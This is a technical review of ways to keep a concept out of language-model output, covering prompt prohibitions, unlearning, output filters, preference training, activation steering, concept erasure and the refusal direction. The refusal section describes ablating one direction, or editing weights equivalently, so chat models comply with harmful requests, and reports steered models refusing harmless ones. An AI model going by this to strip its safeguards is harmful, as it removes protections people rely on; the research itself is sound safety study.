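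In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) put up to 1,024 tokens of distracting text after "Do not mention" and a noun, then measured the noun's probability in nine open models. Text related to the topic produced the largest "rebound", grammatical filler a smaller one, and repetition the smallest. GPT-OSS-20B showed little or no rebound.

Rebound has a particular definition here, which limits what the result can show. For a distractor of relative length $\ell$, it is

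$$\Delta s(\ell)=\log_2 p(X\mid \ell)-\mu_{\text{base}}$$

where $\mu_{\text{base}}$ is the average of $\log_2 p(X)$ after the longest distractors. The ban is in the prompt in both terms. A positive value means only that the word was more likely than it was after the longest distractors, and models tend to favour words that have just appeared, whether or not a ban contained them. Some of the nine, including GPT-2 Small and Pythia-410M, also had no training in following instructions. Mann and colleagues traced most of the effect to 15 or 20 attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention block), largely in the middle layers, whereas Rana found the contest near the end of the network. They studied different models with different methods, so this isn't a contradiction, but it does mean that nobody should assume one location for every model.

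### Prompting against fine-tuning

When the concept is a body of knowledge, the usual alternative to a prohibition is unlearning through further training. In *Guardrail Baselines* (2024), Thaker and colleagues tested how closely a plain instruction could match unlearning for ordinary users. They told models to answer as if they had never known about Harry Potter, and not to reveal that they had unlearned anything. GPT-4 then rated the answers to 300 questions from 0 to 5 for familiarity with the books.

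The instruction halved Llama 2 7B's familiarity score, but 20 steps of fine-tuning lowered it further. The instruction worked better on more capable models. With it, Llama 2 13B scored lower than the fine-tuned 7B model, and GPT-4 did better than every version of Llama 2, fine-tuned or not. GPT-4 did so largely by refusing to discuss the books. Fine-tuned models were more likely to make something up, which for many purposes is worse than an open refusal.

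The same instruction damaged unrelated abilities. On HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most sensible of four continuations of a passage, Llama 2 7B fell from 57.7% to 18.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The fine-tuned version scored 55.7%. On two other tests the score hardly moved, and on a third it fell by about ten points. Because none of these tests involved Harry Potter, Thaker and colleagues suggest that the models were highly sensitive to how a question was presented. A developer should therefore run the ordinary tests with the prohibition in place, even though the weights haven't changed.

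On TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, the prohibition didn't change the model's responses at all. Thaker and colleagues got much further by screening the output. They passed each response to a filter, and if it contained information about a forbidden author, the user saw a refusal. Three versions worked well:

- GPT-4 blocked between 92% and 98% of the answers about forbidden authors and let through more than 99% of the correct answers about others.
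- A small classifier on top of Llama 2 7B blocked at least 97% and let through at least 93%.
- A search for the authors' names blocked 92% to 100% and let everything else through.

With ten forbidden authors on the list, Llama 2 7B without the classifier let through only about 10% of the answers it should have passed. The name search succeeded largely because nearly every question in the TOFU benchmark names the author it concerns, so its success is weak evidence about filtering in general.

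An output filter can't detect hazardous content when the output is a single letter. For multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, Thaker and colleagues first tried telling the model to answer incorrectly if a question could help someone create a weapon. Accuracy on those questions fell from 63.7% to 48.7%, but accuracy on MMLU, a broad academic test, also fell, from 58.1% to 46.1%. An input filter worked better because it kept the prohibition out of prompts that didn't need it. It added an instruction to answer wrongly only to questions it judged too specialised for a general college exam, which reduced accuracy to 47.5% on hazardous biology and 56.6% on MMLU.

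### Choosing the wording

A developer can easily check whether a prohibition is needed by sampling responses without one. If the concept almost never comes up, Rana's low-pressure results are a reason to leave it unmentioned. If it comes up often, a prohibition should help, but the concept will still appear sometimes. The developer can measure the difference by running the same prompts with and without the prohibition.

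The priming results don't settle whether a prohibition should name the concept. Rana proposes replacing "Do not say Paris" with something like "Do not mention any cities", but didn't test this. The closest thing to a test is in the white bear experiments, where describing a concept instead of naming it made practically no difference to similarity, and about as many responses were missing (28 against 33). Broader wording also blocks more than the target concept. A ban on all cities excludes London, and OpenAI's ban on all creatures needed an exception for when they were relevant. For a children's chatbot, "Do not discuss guns" at least specifies exactly what to avoid.

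Many prohibitions also offer a substitute. *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024) studies system prompts that tell a chatbot not to mention one subject (the "pink elephant") and to talk about a related one instead, such as British universities rather than American ones. Offering a substitute was not enough to make the instruction work for OpenHermes 7B, an open model, which mentioned the forbidden subject in 33% of test conversations without the instruction and 36% with it. There is still good reason to expect a substitute to help, since it gives the model something acceptable to say, which Rana's one-word questions did not. But every ban in these experiments came with a substitute, so they can't show how much it contributed.

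There is even less evidence on where to place the ban. Mann and colleagues varied the distance between the ban and the point of measurement, but their definition of rebound makes it hard to tell whether a ban weakens as a conversation grows. Repeating the ban nearer the latest message is reasonable to try. It should be tested on conversations as long as real ones, with related material between the ban and the question, because a test that puts the question straight after the ban may miss any weakening.

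Rewording the prompt isn't enough when a word must never appear. For critical uses, Rana recommends also filtering the finished text. *Don't Say It!* achieved nearly perfect compliance with constrained decoding, which blocks the forbidden tokens as the model writes.

### Training a model to obey the prohibition

A developer who can fine-tune a model can also train it to follow prohibitions in general. This changes the weights without removing any concept. The model learns to follow instructions of the form "do not discuss X", and whoever writes the prompt chooses X later.

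Castricato and colleagues did this with their method, Direct Principle Feedback. With GPT-4's help, they compiled about 2,500 pairs of similar but distinct subjects, such as Nike and Adidas. Another model, StableBeluga2 70B, wrote conversations in which a chatbot drifts from the permitted subject to the forbidden one. It then criticised the chatbot's last reply and rewrote it without the forbidden subject. The original and the rewrite serve as the worse and better replies, so neither people nor a model need to rank a set of answers.

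The team trained on about 162,000 such conversations with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better reply more likely relative to the worse one. For a conversation $x$ with rewritten reply $y^+$ and original reply $y^-$, the quantity that training reduces is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

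where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the model before training and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. Castricato and colleagues set it fairly high, at 0.5, because they wanted to add one ability and leave the rest alone.

They tested the result on pairs of subjects absent from the training data. GPT-4 judged whether each reply mentioned the forbidden subject. On a sample of replies, it agreed with one human annotator 98.5% of the time and with another 94.5% of the time.

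| Model | Mentions without a prohibition | Mentions with one |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 7B | 33% | 36% |
| OpenHermes 7B after training | 34% | 17% |
| OpenHermes 13B | 34% | 34% |
| OpenHermes 13B after training | 34% | 15% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 33% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% |

The middle column hardly changes, so the trained models avoided these subjects only when told to. The 7B model's scores on general tests moved by less than one point. The 13B model lost about 0.2 points out of 10 on a conversation test and gained slightly on other tests. It still broke the prohibition in roughly one conversation in seven, but the test set was deliberately hard, and in some conversations the user asked about the forbidden subject directly.

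Newer models have improved at the simplest version of the task. The models in *Don't Say It!* were fairly good at avoiding forbidden words, although avoiding a few words in a short description is easier than keeping a long conversation off a subject. Castricato and colleagues trained and tested with one forbidden subject at a time, and left for later work the bans on whole categories and on several subjects at once that a children's chatbot would need.

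## Steering activations: finding a concept's direction and removing it

Unlike a prohibition, activation steering does not rely on the model to follow an instruction, but the developer first has to find a direction that corresponds to the concept.

### From example texts to a steering vector

The usual way to find a direction is *difference in means*. The developer collects texts with and without the concept, runs them through the model and records the activations at one layer. With $H^+$ for the activations from texts that contain the concept and $H^-$ for the rest, the vector and its unit-length version are

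$$w=\frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{h\in H^+}h-\frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{h\in H^-}h,\qquad \hat r=\frac{w}{\|w\|}$$

Finding a concept's direction takes little data. For *AxBench*, Wu and colleagues used 144 examples per concept, half of which contained the concept. A commercial model wrote that half, and the texts for one concept cost less than a cent.

The texts should differ in the concept and as little else as possible. If every text about guns is a news report and every other text is a recipe, the vector will also point from recipes towards news. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) introduced this kind of bias into the training data for ten AxBench concepts by drawing about 90% of the examples from one group of topics. A vector based on differences between averages had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the direction for that topic, where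 1 would mean the same direction. Its steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306 out of 2, and removing the topic direction raised it to 0.583. Their own method scored 0.543 without topic labels. It compares the target with other concepts and keeps only the part of the vector that lies along directions where the target's activations vary more than the others' do. A simpler precaution is to pair each text about guns with one of similar style and length about another subject, such as fishing.

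Next, the developer chooses a layer. *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function* (Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, 2024) found that a poorly chosen layer either had no effect or made the model write nonsense, and that layers near the middle worked best. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) had more success suppressing facts about particular authors about a quarter of the way through the network. The paper suggests that models encode facts about particular people and things earlier than abstract behaviours. The best layer therefore depends on the concept, so the developer has to search for it.

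The choice of token positions matters both when recording activations and when changing them. Marshall and colleagues recorded activations at the last token of each prompt, where the model is about to begin its answer, but steered at every token. Turani and colleagues averaged activations over all the tokens in a text. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) steered models towards personality traits and found that it made little difference whether they changed activations in both the question and the response or only in the response.

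A direction that detects a concept well may still steer badly. In *AxBench*, a linear probe and difference in means detected concepts almost equally well, each scoring a text with the concept above a text without it about 94% of the time. When the same directions were used for steering, the probe's scored 0.098 out of 2 and the difference-in-means direction scored 0.239.

The developer then picks an operation and tunes its strength on prompts kept separate from the final test. Wu and colleagues tried to add concepts to responses, testing 14 strengths for each concept. Stronger steering consistently made responses less relevant to the instruction, and in earlier layers it eventually made the concept less noticeable too. A sensible choice for removing a concept is the lowest strength that keeps it out of responses to prompts that normally elicit it.

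### Ablation, subtraction and one-sided removal

An invented activation with only three numbers shows how the operations differ. Let $h=(2,3,1)$ and $\hat r=(0.6,0.8,0)$. The component of $h$ along $\hat r$ is

$$h\cdot\hat r=2(0.6)+3(0.8)+1(0)=3.6$$

Ablation subtracts exactly this much of the direction, leaving a component of zero:

$$(2,3,1)-3.6\,(0.6,0.8,0)=(-0.16,\,0.12,\,1)$$

Plain subtraction removes the same amount from every activation. Subtracting $5\hat r$ gives $(-1,-1,1)$, whose component along $\hat r$ is $-1.4$, so the subtraction overshoots zero. If the original component had been 8, the same subtraction would have left 3. One setting can therefore be too strong for one token and too weak for another.

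A one-sided version ablates only when the component is positive:

$$h\leftarrow h-\max(0,\;h\cdot\hat r)\,\hat r$$

For $h$ this gives the same result as ablation. The two differ on an activation whose component is already negative, such as $(-1,-1,1)$:

| Operation | Result for $(2,3,1)$, component 3.6 | Result for $(-1,-1,1)$, component $-1.4$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | $(-0.16, 0.12, 1)$, component 0 | $(-0.16, 0.12, 1)$, component 0 |
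| Subtracting $5\hat r$ | $(-1,-1,1)$, component $-1.4$ | $(-4,-5,1)$, component $-6.4$ |
| One-sided ablation | $(-0.16, 0.12, 1)$, component 0 | No change |

In the last column, ablation raises the component from $-1.4$ to 0, which moves the activation *towards* the concept. A developer who wants to keep out a topic such as guns has no reason to do that. But some directions have opposite meanings at their two ends, such as positive and negative sentiment, and a developer who wants neither in the output would choose ordinary ablation.

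### When zero is not neutral

Both kinds of ablation treat a component of zero as the absence of the concept. Marshall and colleagues point out that this often isn't so. Typical activations can lie far from zero, and texts that never mention guns may still have a sizeable average component along the gun direction. They therefore add a constant, which makes the operation *affine* rather than linear. With $\mu^-$ for the average activation of texts without the concept, the corrected version is

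$$h\leftarrow h-(h\cdot\hat r)\,\hat r+(\mu^-\cdot\hat r)\,\hat r$$

Suppose activations from texts without guns have an average component of 2 along the gun direction. Ordinary ablation would reduce $h$'s component from 3.6 to 0, well below normal. The corrected version gives $(1.04, 1.72, 1)$, whose component is 2. A one-sided version would change only activations whose component is above 2.

The correction made a large difference in one model, a recurrent network called Hermes Eagle RWKV v5. When Marshall and colleagues ablated its refusal direction (discussed in the next section) without the correction, the model produced strings of digits and fragments of words. With the correction, it wrote coherent text. Ordinary ablation had worked on several transformers, so a developer may not need the correction, but it requires storing only one more number per direction.

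### What LEACE proves about erasure

Even if the activations have a neutral component along one direction, they may still hold other traces of the concept. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, call a concept *linearly guarded* if no linear classifier can predict it from the activations better than a constant guess, under any convex measure of error. They proved that an edit achieves this exactly when the average edited activation is the same with the concept as without it.

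One half of the proof starts from the fact that a linear classifier's average output over a group of texts equals its output at the group's average activation. For a convex measure of error, Jensen's inequality then implies that the classifier can do no better on the real activations than it would if each were replaced by its group's average. If the groups have the same average, these replacements are all identical, so the classifier can't use them to tell the groups apart.

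For a concept that is either present or absent, ablating the difference-in-means direction already satisfies this condition, because the two averages differ only along that direction. LEACE satisfies it with the smallest possible change to the activations, measured by average squared distance:

$$\text{LEACE}(h)=h-W^{+}PW\,(h-\mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of the activations. The matrix $W$ rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction, $P$ picks out the part that correlates with the concept, and $W^{+}$ reverses the rescaling. Because the formula subtracts $\mu$ first, it moves activations towards their average rather than towards zero. After LEACE was applied to activations from short biographies, a linear classifier could predict gender from them no better than chance. Accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

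The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. Suppose the activations' component along some direction is $-1$ for half the texts about guns, $+1$ for the other half, and 0 for all other texts. Both groups average zero, so a linear classifier can't separate them, but a rule based on distance from zero classifies every text correctly. The model's feed-forward blocks are nonlinear and could use such a pattern. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical edit can block every nonlinear classifier without severely damaging the activations, unless someone knows in detail how the data arose.

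The guarantee that no linear classifier can detect the concept also applies only to the data used to calculate the edit, taken as a whole. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) used LEACE to remove information about chest tubes from representations of chest X-rays. The tubes were strongly associated with a diagnosis of collapsed lung. After the edit, a classifier could still detect them among patients with the same diagnosis. In a language model, a linear classifier might similarly fail to detect the concept of guns across all texts but still detect it among texts about history.

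Later layers may also reintroduce the concept, from nonlinear traces or from token positions that the developer did not edit. Belrose and colleagues address this with *concept scrubbing*, which applies LEACE at every layer. They calculate the edits in order from the first layer to the last, because each edit changes the activations that the next layer receives. Edits calculated separately on the original model might not fully erase the concept when applied together.

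Belrose and colleagues tested scrubbing on parts of speech, such as noun and verb. In LLaMA 7B, the error in predicting text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. The model evidently relies on parts of speech, but they are much more basic to language than guns are. Belrose and colleagues called for tests on narrower concepts and on the text models write. In preliminary experiments on refusal, Marshall and colleagues found that LEACE gave no better control than their affine method, and often gave worse control.

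### Clamping features from a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) provides a large set of directions without a separate collection of texts for each concept. It is a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of features:

$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h+b),\qquad h\approx\sum_j z_j d_j+b'$$

The number $z_j$ is the strength of feature $j$, and $d_j$ is its direction. The function $\sigma$ sets weak features to zero. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many features at once. Afterwards, a person or another language model labels each feature by examining the texts that activate it.

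*Clamping* holds a feature at a chosen value $c$, usually only when it is active:

$$h\leftarrow h+(c-z_j)\,d_j$$

Setting $c$ to zero removes the feature's contribution, and a negative value pushes the activation the other way.

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, used clamping to suppress knowledge of hazardous biology in a small Gemma model. One feature, number 9163, responds to text about evolution, mutation and adaptation. Its strength reached 10.88 on the biology material and only 2.6 on ordinary web text. For comparison, they tried random features that were active on the same test question. Some had no effect and others did a lot of unrelated damage, while features related to biology suppressed the knowledge with few side effects. But the label for feature 9163 would fit a school lesson on natural selection just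 as well, so clamping it could easily affect harmless biology too.

Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) warn in *Don't Forget It!* that training an SAE and labelling its features is slow and expensive. In practice, this limits the approach to models that already have a published SAE. The features also may not match the concept a developer has in mind. In *AxBench*, steering with SAE features worked less well than steering with difference in means. Wu and colleagues attribute this partly to the automatic labels, which tended to describe individual tokens and miss more abstract ideas.

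### Steering only when the concept comes up

Plain subtraction and ablation change the model's activations on every request, including those unrelated to the concept. A *gate* turns steering on only when the concept is detected. Khoriaty and colleagues used SAE features to determine when to steer, and steered by clamping SAE features. Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, combined SAE features with a classifier that determines when to intervene. Earlier SAE methods had done worse than unlearning by training, but this one outperformed the leading training methods.

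The gate can also be outside the model. Turani and colleagues use a separate 22-million-parameter encoder to compare each request with clusters of the material to be forgotten. If the request is similar enough to one or more clusters, their system takes the average activations stored for those clusters and removes the component they share with material to be kept. It subtracts the result from the residual stream, then rescales the activation to its original length so that only its direction changes.

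On the cybersecurity part of WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, this lowered the accuracy of Zephyr 7B from 43.1% to 26.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy on MMLU, the broad academic test, fell by less than one point. The gate was essential for smaller models. When Turani and colleagues applied a single vector to every request, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's score for general usefulness dropped to zero.

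They also tested whether the steering contributed anything by keeping the gate but replacing the steering with an instruction to refuse. On a measure of forgetting where higher is better, the instruction scored 0.13 and steering scored 0.68. Under the instruction, the model still gave the answer's text a high probability, whereas steering lowered that probability. Steering can also remove too much. On a benchmark of news articles, a model retrained without the articles still scored 33.1 on questions about them, whereas the steered model scored 0.7.

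A gated system is only as good as its detector. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder*, make this precise for a system that intervenes only when a detector responds. If the intervention itself never leaks, then

$$\text{average leakage}\le\epsilon_f L_{\max},\qquad \text{average damage}\le\epsilon_r U_{\max}$$

Here $\epsilon_f$ is the share of relevant cases the detector misses, and $\epsilon_r$ is the share of irrelevant cases that trigger it. $L_{\max}$ and $U_{\max}$ are the worst possible leakage and damage in a single case.

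Turani and colleagues' gate responded to 86% of the questions about forgotten authors and about 1% of unrelated inputs. If a gate with the same error rates checked 100,000 messages to a children's chatbot, 100 of them about guns, it would steer 86 of those and about 1,000 harmless ones. When a concept is rare, even a small false alarm rate can mean that most of the steered messages are harmless, so the steering has to be mild enough to leave a harmless conversation usable.

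Li and colleagues' own system uses SAE features for detection. It records how often each feature is active, its highest strength, and its highest strength in the first 64 tokens of the response, and a simple classifier combines these figures. When the classifier detects the unwanted knowledge, the system makes the model answer "I don't know". Accuracy on the cybersecurity questions fell from about 32% to 0% in two small models, while accuracy on MMLU fell by 0.5 and 1.4 points. Guessing would score well above 0%, so this result shows that the detector recognised the questions, not that the model had lost the knowledge. Some false alarms came from a feature that responded to confident openings such as "The correct answer is". The detector had learned this style along with the subject because such phrases were common in the cybersecurity examples used to train it.

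### AxBench: how steering compares with prompting

Wu and colleagues compared methods on 500 concepts with Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The scores below are out of 2, averaged over two layers in each model.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trained changes to activations) | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model and 20 concepts only) | 0.676 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (a trained steering vector) | 0.543 |
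| Difference in means | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 |

On AxBench, prompting came first and fine-tuning second, with most steering methods far behind. The categories overlap somewhat, because Wu and colleagues count LoReFT as fine-tuning even though it changes activations. Steering has improved since, partly through methods such as RePS that train vectors on preferences. But when Xenos and colleagues repeated the comparison with their own method in 2026, prompting still led, with a score of 1.03 to 0.84 on Gemma 2 9B.

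However, AxBench tests *inserting* a concept, so its ranking may not hold for keeping one out. Naming a concept helps when a prompt asks for it, but naming a forbidden word can backfire, as Rana found. Inserting a concept with a vector also requires the model to write sensible sentences about it, while suppressing one only requires the model to write about something else. AxBench also tested steering by adding a vector, so its main results provide little evidence about ablation.

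### Why prompts steer better than constant vectors

Heyman and Vandeputte offer an explanation for prompting's lead. They ran the same response through a model with and without a steering prompt, then subtracted one set of activations from the other at each token $i$:

$$\Delta_i=h_i^{\text{with prompt}}-h_i^{\text{without prompt}}$$

With a prompt, $\Delta_i$ was large at some tokens and close to zero at many others. When the prompt asked for flattery, the strongest effects were at sentence boundaries and at points where the response could turn towards flattery or away from it. A standard steering vector pushes equally hard on every token, including those where the prompt would have changed almost nothing.

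They therefore trained steering to imitate prompts, which they call Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR):

$$h_i\leftarrow h_i+\alpha\,\max(0,\;h_i\cdot u+b)\,v$$

The vector $v$ sets the direction, and $\alpha$ sets the overall strength. The vector $u$ and the number $b$ determine how strongly to steer each token, based on its activation. In the version that did best on AxBench, training adjusts $u$, $b$ and $v$ at every layer until the activations resemble those the prompt produces.

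On the AxBench concepts for layer 20, this version scored 0.871 with Gemma 2 2B and 1.120 with the 9B model, compared with 0.731 and 1.075 for prompting. Difference in means at a single layer scored 0.178 and 0.322, while constant vectors trained in the same way as this version at every layer scored 0.783 and 1.053. Most of the improvement on this benchmark therefore came from better training and from steering every layer, rather than from varying the strength.

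Varying the steering strength mattered more for instructions about the format of a response. In Phi-3 mini, compliance was 11.9% without steering, 11.6% with a trained constant vector at one layer, and 62.8% with a version that used variable strengths. A prompt alone achieved 72.5%, and adding variable steering to the prompt raised compliance to 89.8%. Heyman and Vandeputte conclude that a single direction can't reproduce the effect of more complex instructions.

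Changing only selected numbers in an activation may also help. In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 2 7B towards correct answers to yes-or-no questions. Changing all 128 numbers in the output of one attention head raised accuracy from 70.5% to at most 73.7%, while changing a single well-chosen number raised it to 74.5%. Changing other numbers in the same head made the answers worse, so steering the whole vector mixed helpful changes with harmful ones.

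When the goal is to remove a concept, the problem with constant vectors applies mainly to plain subtraction. Ablation already changes each token by a different amount, because it removes however much of the direction is present, and the one-sided version leaves many tokens unchanged. Heyman and Vandeputte didn't compare PSR with ablation, and their benchmarks mostly reward adding something to a response. Whether learned strengths would keep guns out of a conversation better than ablation has yet to be tested.

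## The refusal direction: one removal, done in activations or in weights

Refusal is the best-studied example of removing a whole type of output through one direction. It shows how much a single direction can control a behaviour, and it allows a direct comparison between steering and weight editing, because the two can have exactly the same effect for refusal.

### The 2024 experiments

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the mean activation on harmless requests from the mean activation on harmful ones. The models had refused nearly all of a set of 100 harmful requests, but largely stopped refusing them when the researchers ablated the resulting direction at every layer and token. When the researchers instead added the vector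 at one layer, the models refused harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

The team searched the responses for refusal phrases and had a second model judge whether the content was unsafe. When asked for proof that the Earth is flat, one altered model used no refusal phrase but explained that no such proof exists, so it had retained the relevant factual knowledge even though it no longer declined the request.

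Adding and removing the direction both changed the output, which is stronger evidence than a probe could provide, but doesn't establish what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues named it for its effect and acknowledge that it might represent harm or danger.

### The same edit in the weights

Arditi and colleagues also proved that a permanent edit to the weights can have exactly the same effect as ablation. Let $P=I-\hat r\hat r^{\mathsf T}$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, so that $Px$ is the activation $x$ without its component along $\hat r$. Each block adds $Wt$ to the residual stream, where $W$ is the block's output matrix and $t$ is that matrix's input. The edit replaces every $W$ with $PW$ and applies the same projection to the matrix that turns tokens into vectors and to any constant terms (biases).

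Take two copies of a model, one with ablation at every step and one with edited weights. Suppose that before some block their streams are identical and have no component along $\hat r$. Then $Px=x$, and because both blocks read the same activations, they compute the same $t$. In the ablated copy, the stream after the block is

$$P(x+Wt)=Px+PWt=x+(PW)t$$

The right-hand side is what the edited copy computes. It has no component along $\hat r$ either, so the same reasoning applies to the next block. Both copies also start with the same vectors, because projecting a token's vector gives the same result whether it is done inside the embedding matrix or just after it. The copies therefore have the same activations at every layer and token, and give every possible next token the same probability.

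For example, let $\hat r=(0.6,0.8,0)$ and let the stream be $(-0.16,0.12,1)$, which has no component along $\hat r$. If a block adds $(1,2,0)$, the sum is $(0.84,2.12,1)$. Its component along $\hat r$ is 2.2, and ablation leaves $(-0.48,0.36,1)$. In the edited copy, the block adds $(-0.32,0.24,0)$ instead, and the sum is also $(-0.48,0.36,1)$.

The proof assumes that each block's output is added directly to the residual stream. Some models, such as Gemma 2, first rescale each entry of the output separately, which can restore a component that the weight edit removed.

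### When steering and editing differ

A projected matrix treats every request and every token alike, so direct edits can reproduce only some kinds of steering:

| Steering | Can a direct edit to the existing weights do exactly the same? |
|---|---|
| Ablation at every layer and token | Yes, by projecting everything that writes to the stream |
| Setting the component to one fixed value at every layer and token | Yes, by the same projection plus a constant in every token's starting vector |
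| Adding a constant vector to every token at one layer | Yes, by changing a bias |
| Ablation at some layers only | Not in general, because earlier additions travel along the stream without passing through a matrix |
| Ablation at some tokens only | No, because all tokens share the same weights |
| One-sided ablation | No, because it depends on the sign of the total component |
| Gated steering | No, because it depends on the request |

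Suppose earlier blocks have left a component of $-5$ and the next block adds 3. The total, $-2$, is negative, so one-sided ablation leaves it unchanged. If the earlier component had been $+5$, the ablation would have removed all 8. The block's matrix writes the same 3 in both cases, so no fixed change to the matrix can reproduce both results.

Removing only part of the component causes a different problem. If a developer halves the component at every step, an early contribution of 4 shrinks to 2, then 1, then 0.5 as it moves along the stream. Halving what each matrix writes would halve that contribution only once, to 2.

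Subtracting a constant vector from the activations is the same as subtracting it from the bias of the preceding feed-forward block. Arditi and colleagues found that this stopped refusals about as well as ablation but disturbed ordinary text more. On Gemma 7B's own answers to harmless requests, the prediction error (cross-entropy loss) rose from 0.201 to 0.228 with ablation and to 0.656 with subtraction. Activations on harmless requests have a much smaller component along the refusal direction, so subtracting a fixed amount pushed them far outside their usual range.

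### What else removal changed

Arditi and colleagues then ran the edited models on standard tests. For the largest model in each family, scores changed by the following number of points:

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K (school mathematics) | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | +0.1 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | −0.1 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
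| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

Apart from TruthfulQA, most changes across the 13 models were too small to distinguish from noise. The clearest exception was Qwen 7B, which lost 2.0 points on MMLU and 6.3 on GSM8K.

Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell in all 13 models, by as much as 5.9 points. Many of its questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss. Asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama 3 8B rejected the premise, whereas the edited model suggested reasons for a cover-up. Declining a request and contradicting a false premise may therefore depend partly on the same direction.

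A better choice of direction reduces this loss. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) compared difference in means with directions they found by optimisation, with a penalty for changing answers to harmless requests. Across seven models, most of them newer, ablating the difference-in-means direction lowered TruthfulQA scores by 3.0 to 8.3 points, while ablating the optimised directions lowered them by 1.8 to 4.4. MMLU scores changed by at most 2.6 points with either method.

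### How the system prompt interferes

An instruction can partly undo the edit. Arditi and colleagues gave edited models 159 harmful requests, with and without the system prompt that each model uses by default, and measured how often they complied:

| Edited model | With its system prompt | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
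| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Arditi and colleagues doubt that the wording of the system prompts alone explains the difference, and suggest that Llama 2 may respond more strongly to system prompts in general. Llama 2's prompt forbids harmful content at some length, while Qwen's only tells the model to be a helpful assistant. But the edited Qwen 7B still complied with 75.5% of the requests when given Llama 2's prompt. The team also tried 12 different system prompts on both 7B models. Compliance averaged 30.0% for Llama 2, with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, and 76.7% for Qwen, with a standard deviation of 5.9.

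Llama 2 can evidently refuse without the ablated direction, at least when instructed to. A developer who edits out a behaviour should therefore test the model with the system prompt they plan to deploy.

### One direction or several

Removing one direction can stop most refusals even if other directions are also involved. Wollschläger and colleagues looked for whole regions of activation space in which every direction controls refusal. They describe such a region as a *cone*, which contains every combination of a few basis directions $b_1,\dots,b_N$ with weights that are not negative:

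$$\Big\{\textstyle\sum_i\lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i\ge 0\Big\}\setminus\{0\}$$

The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. In smaller models, many directions in the larger cones had little effect.

The basis directions are at right angles, but this doesn't make them independent. If $r\cdot v=0$, ablating $v$ leaves the component along $r$ unchanged at that point in the network:

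$$r\cdot\big(x-(x\cdot v)\,v\big)=r\cdot x$$

Later blocks are nonlinear, however, so ablating one direction can still affect the other. When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated either of two perpendicular refusal directions, the other also became weaker in later layers. They therefore set a stricter condition, that ablating one direction must not change how strongly the other appears at any layer. Several directions came close to meeting it and still affected refusal, though each new one tended to have less effect than the last. Perhaps a refusal usually needs several signals at once, so losing any of them can prevent it.

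*Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) found five directions in Qwen3 8B that differ greatly in importance. Ablating the others without the leading one had much less effect. Adding the second direction made the model refuse some harmless requests but soon led to nonsense, and adding the fifth never caused a refusal. The paper leaves open whether an implementation mistake explains this.

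Models also decline requests for reasons other than safety, such as missing information or a task they can't perform. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 types of refusal in three models. The cosine similarity between two types was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost at right angles. Yet adding any of them had nearly the same effect on how often a model refused. In Gemma 2 9B, each raised the refusal rate to at least 92% for harmful requests and 93% for harmless ones. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal. Some produced warnings about harm, while others produced short expressions of confusion or reminders that the model isn't human.

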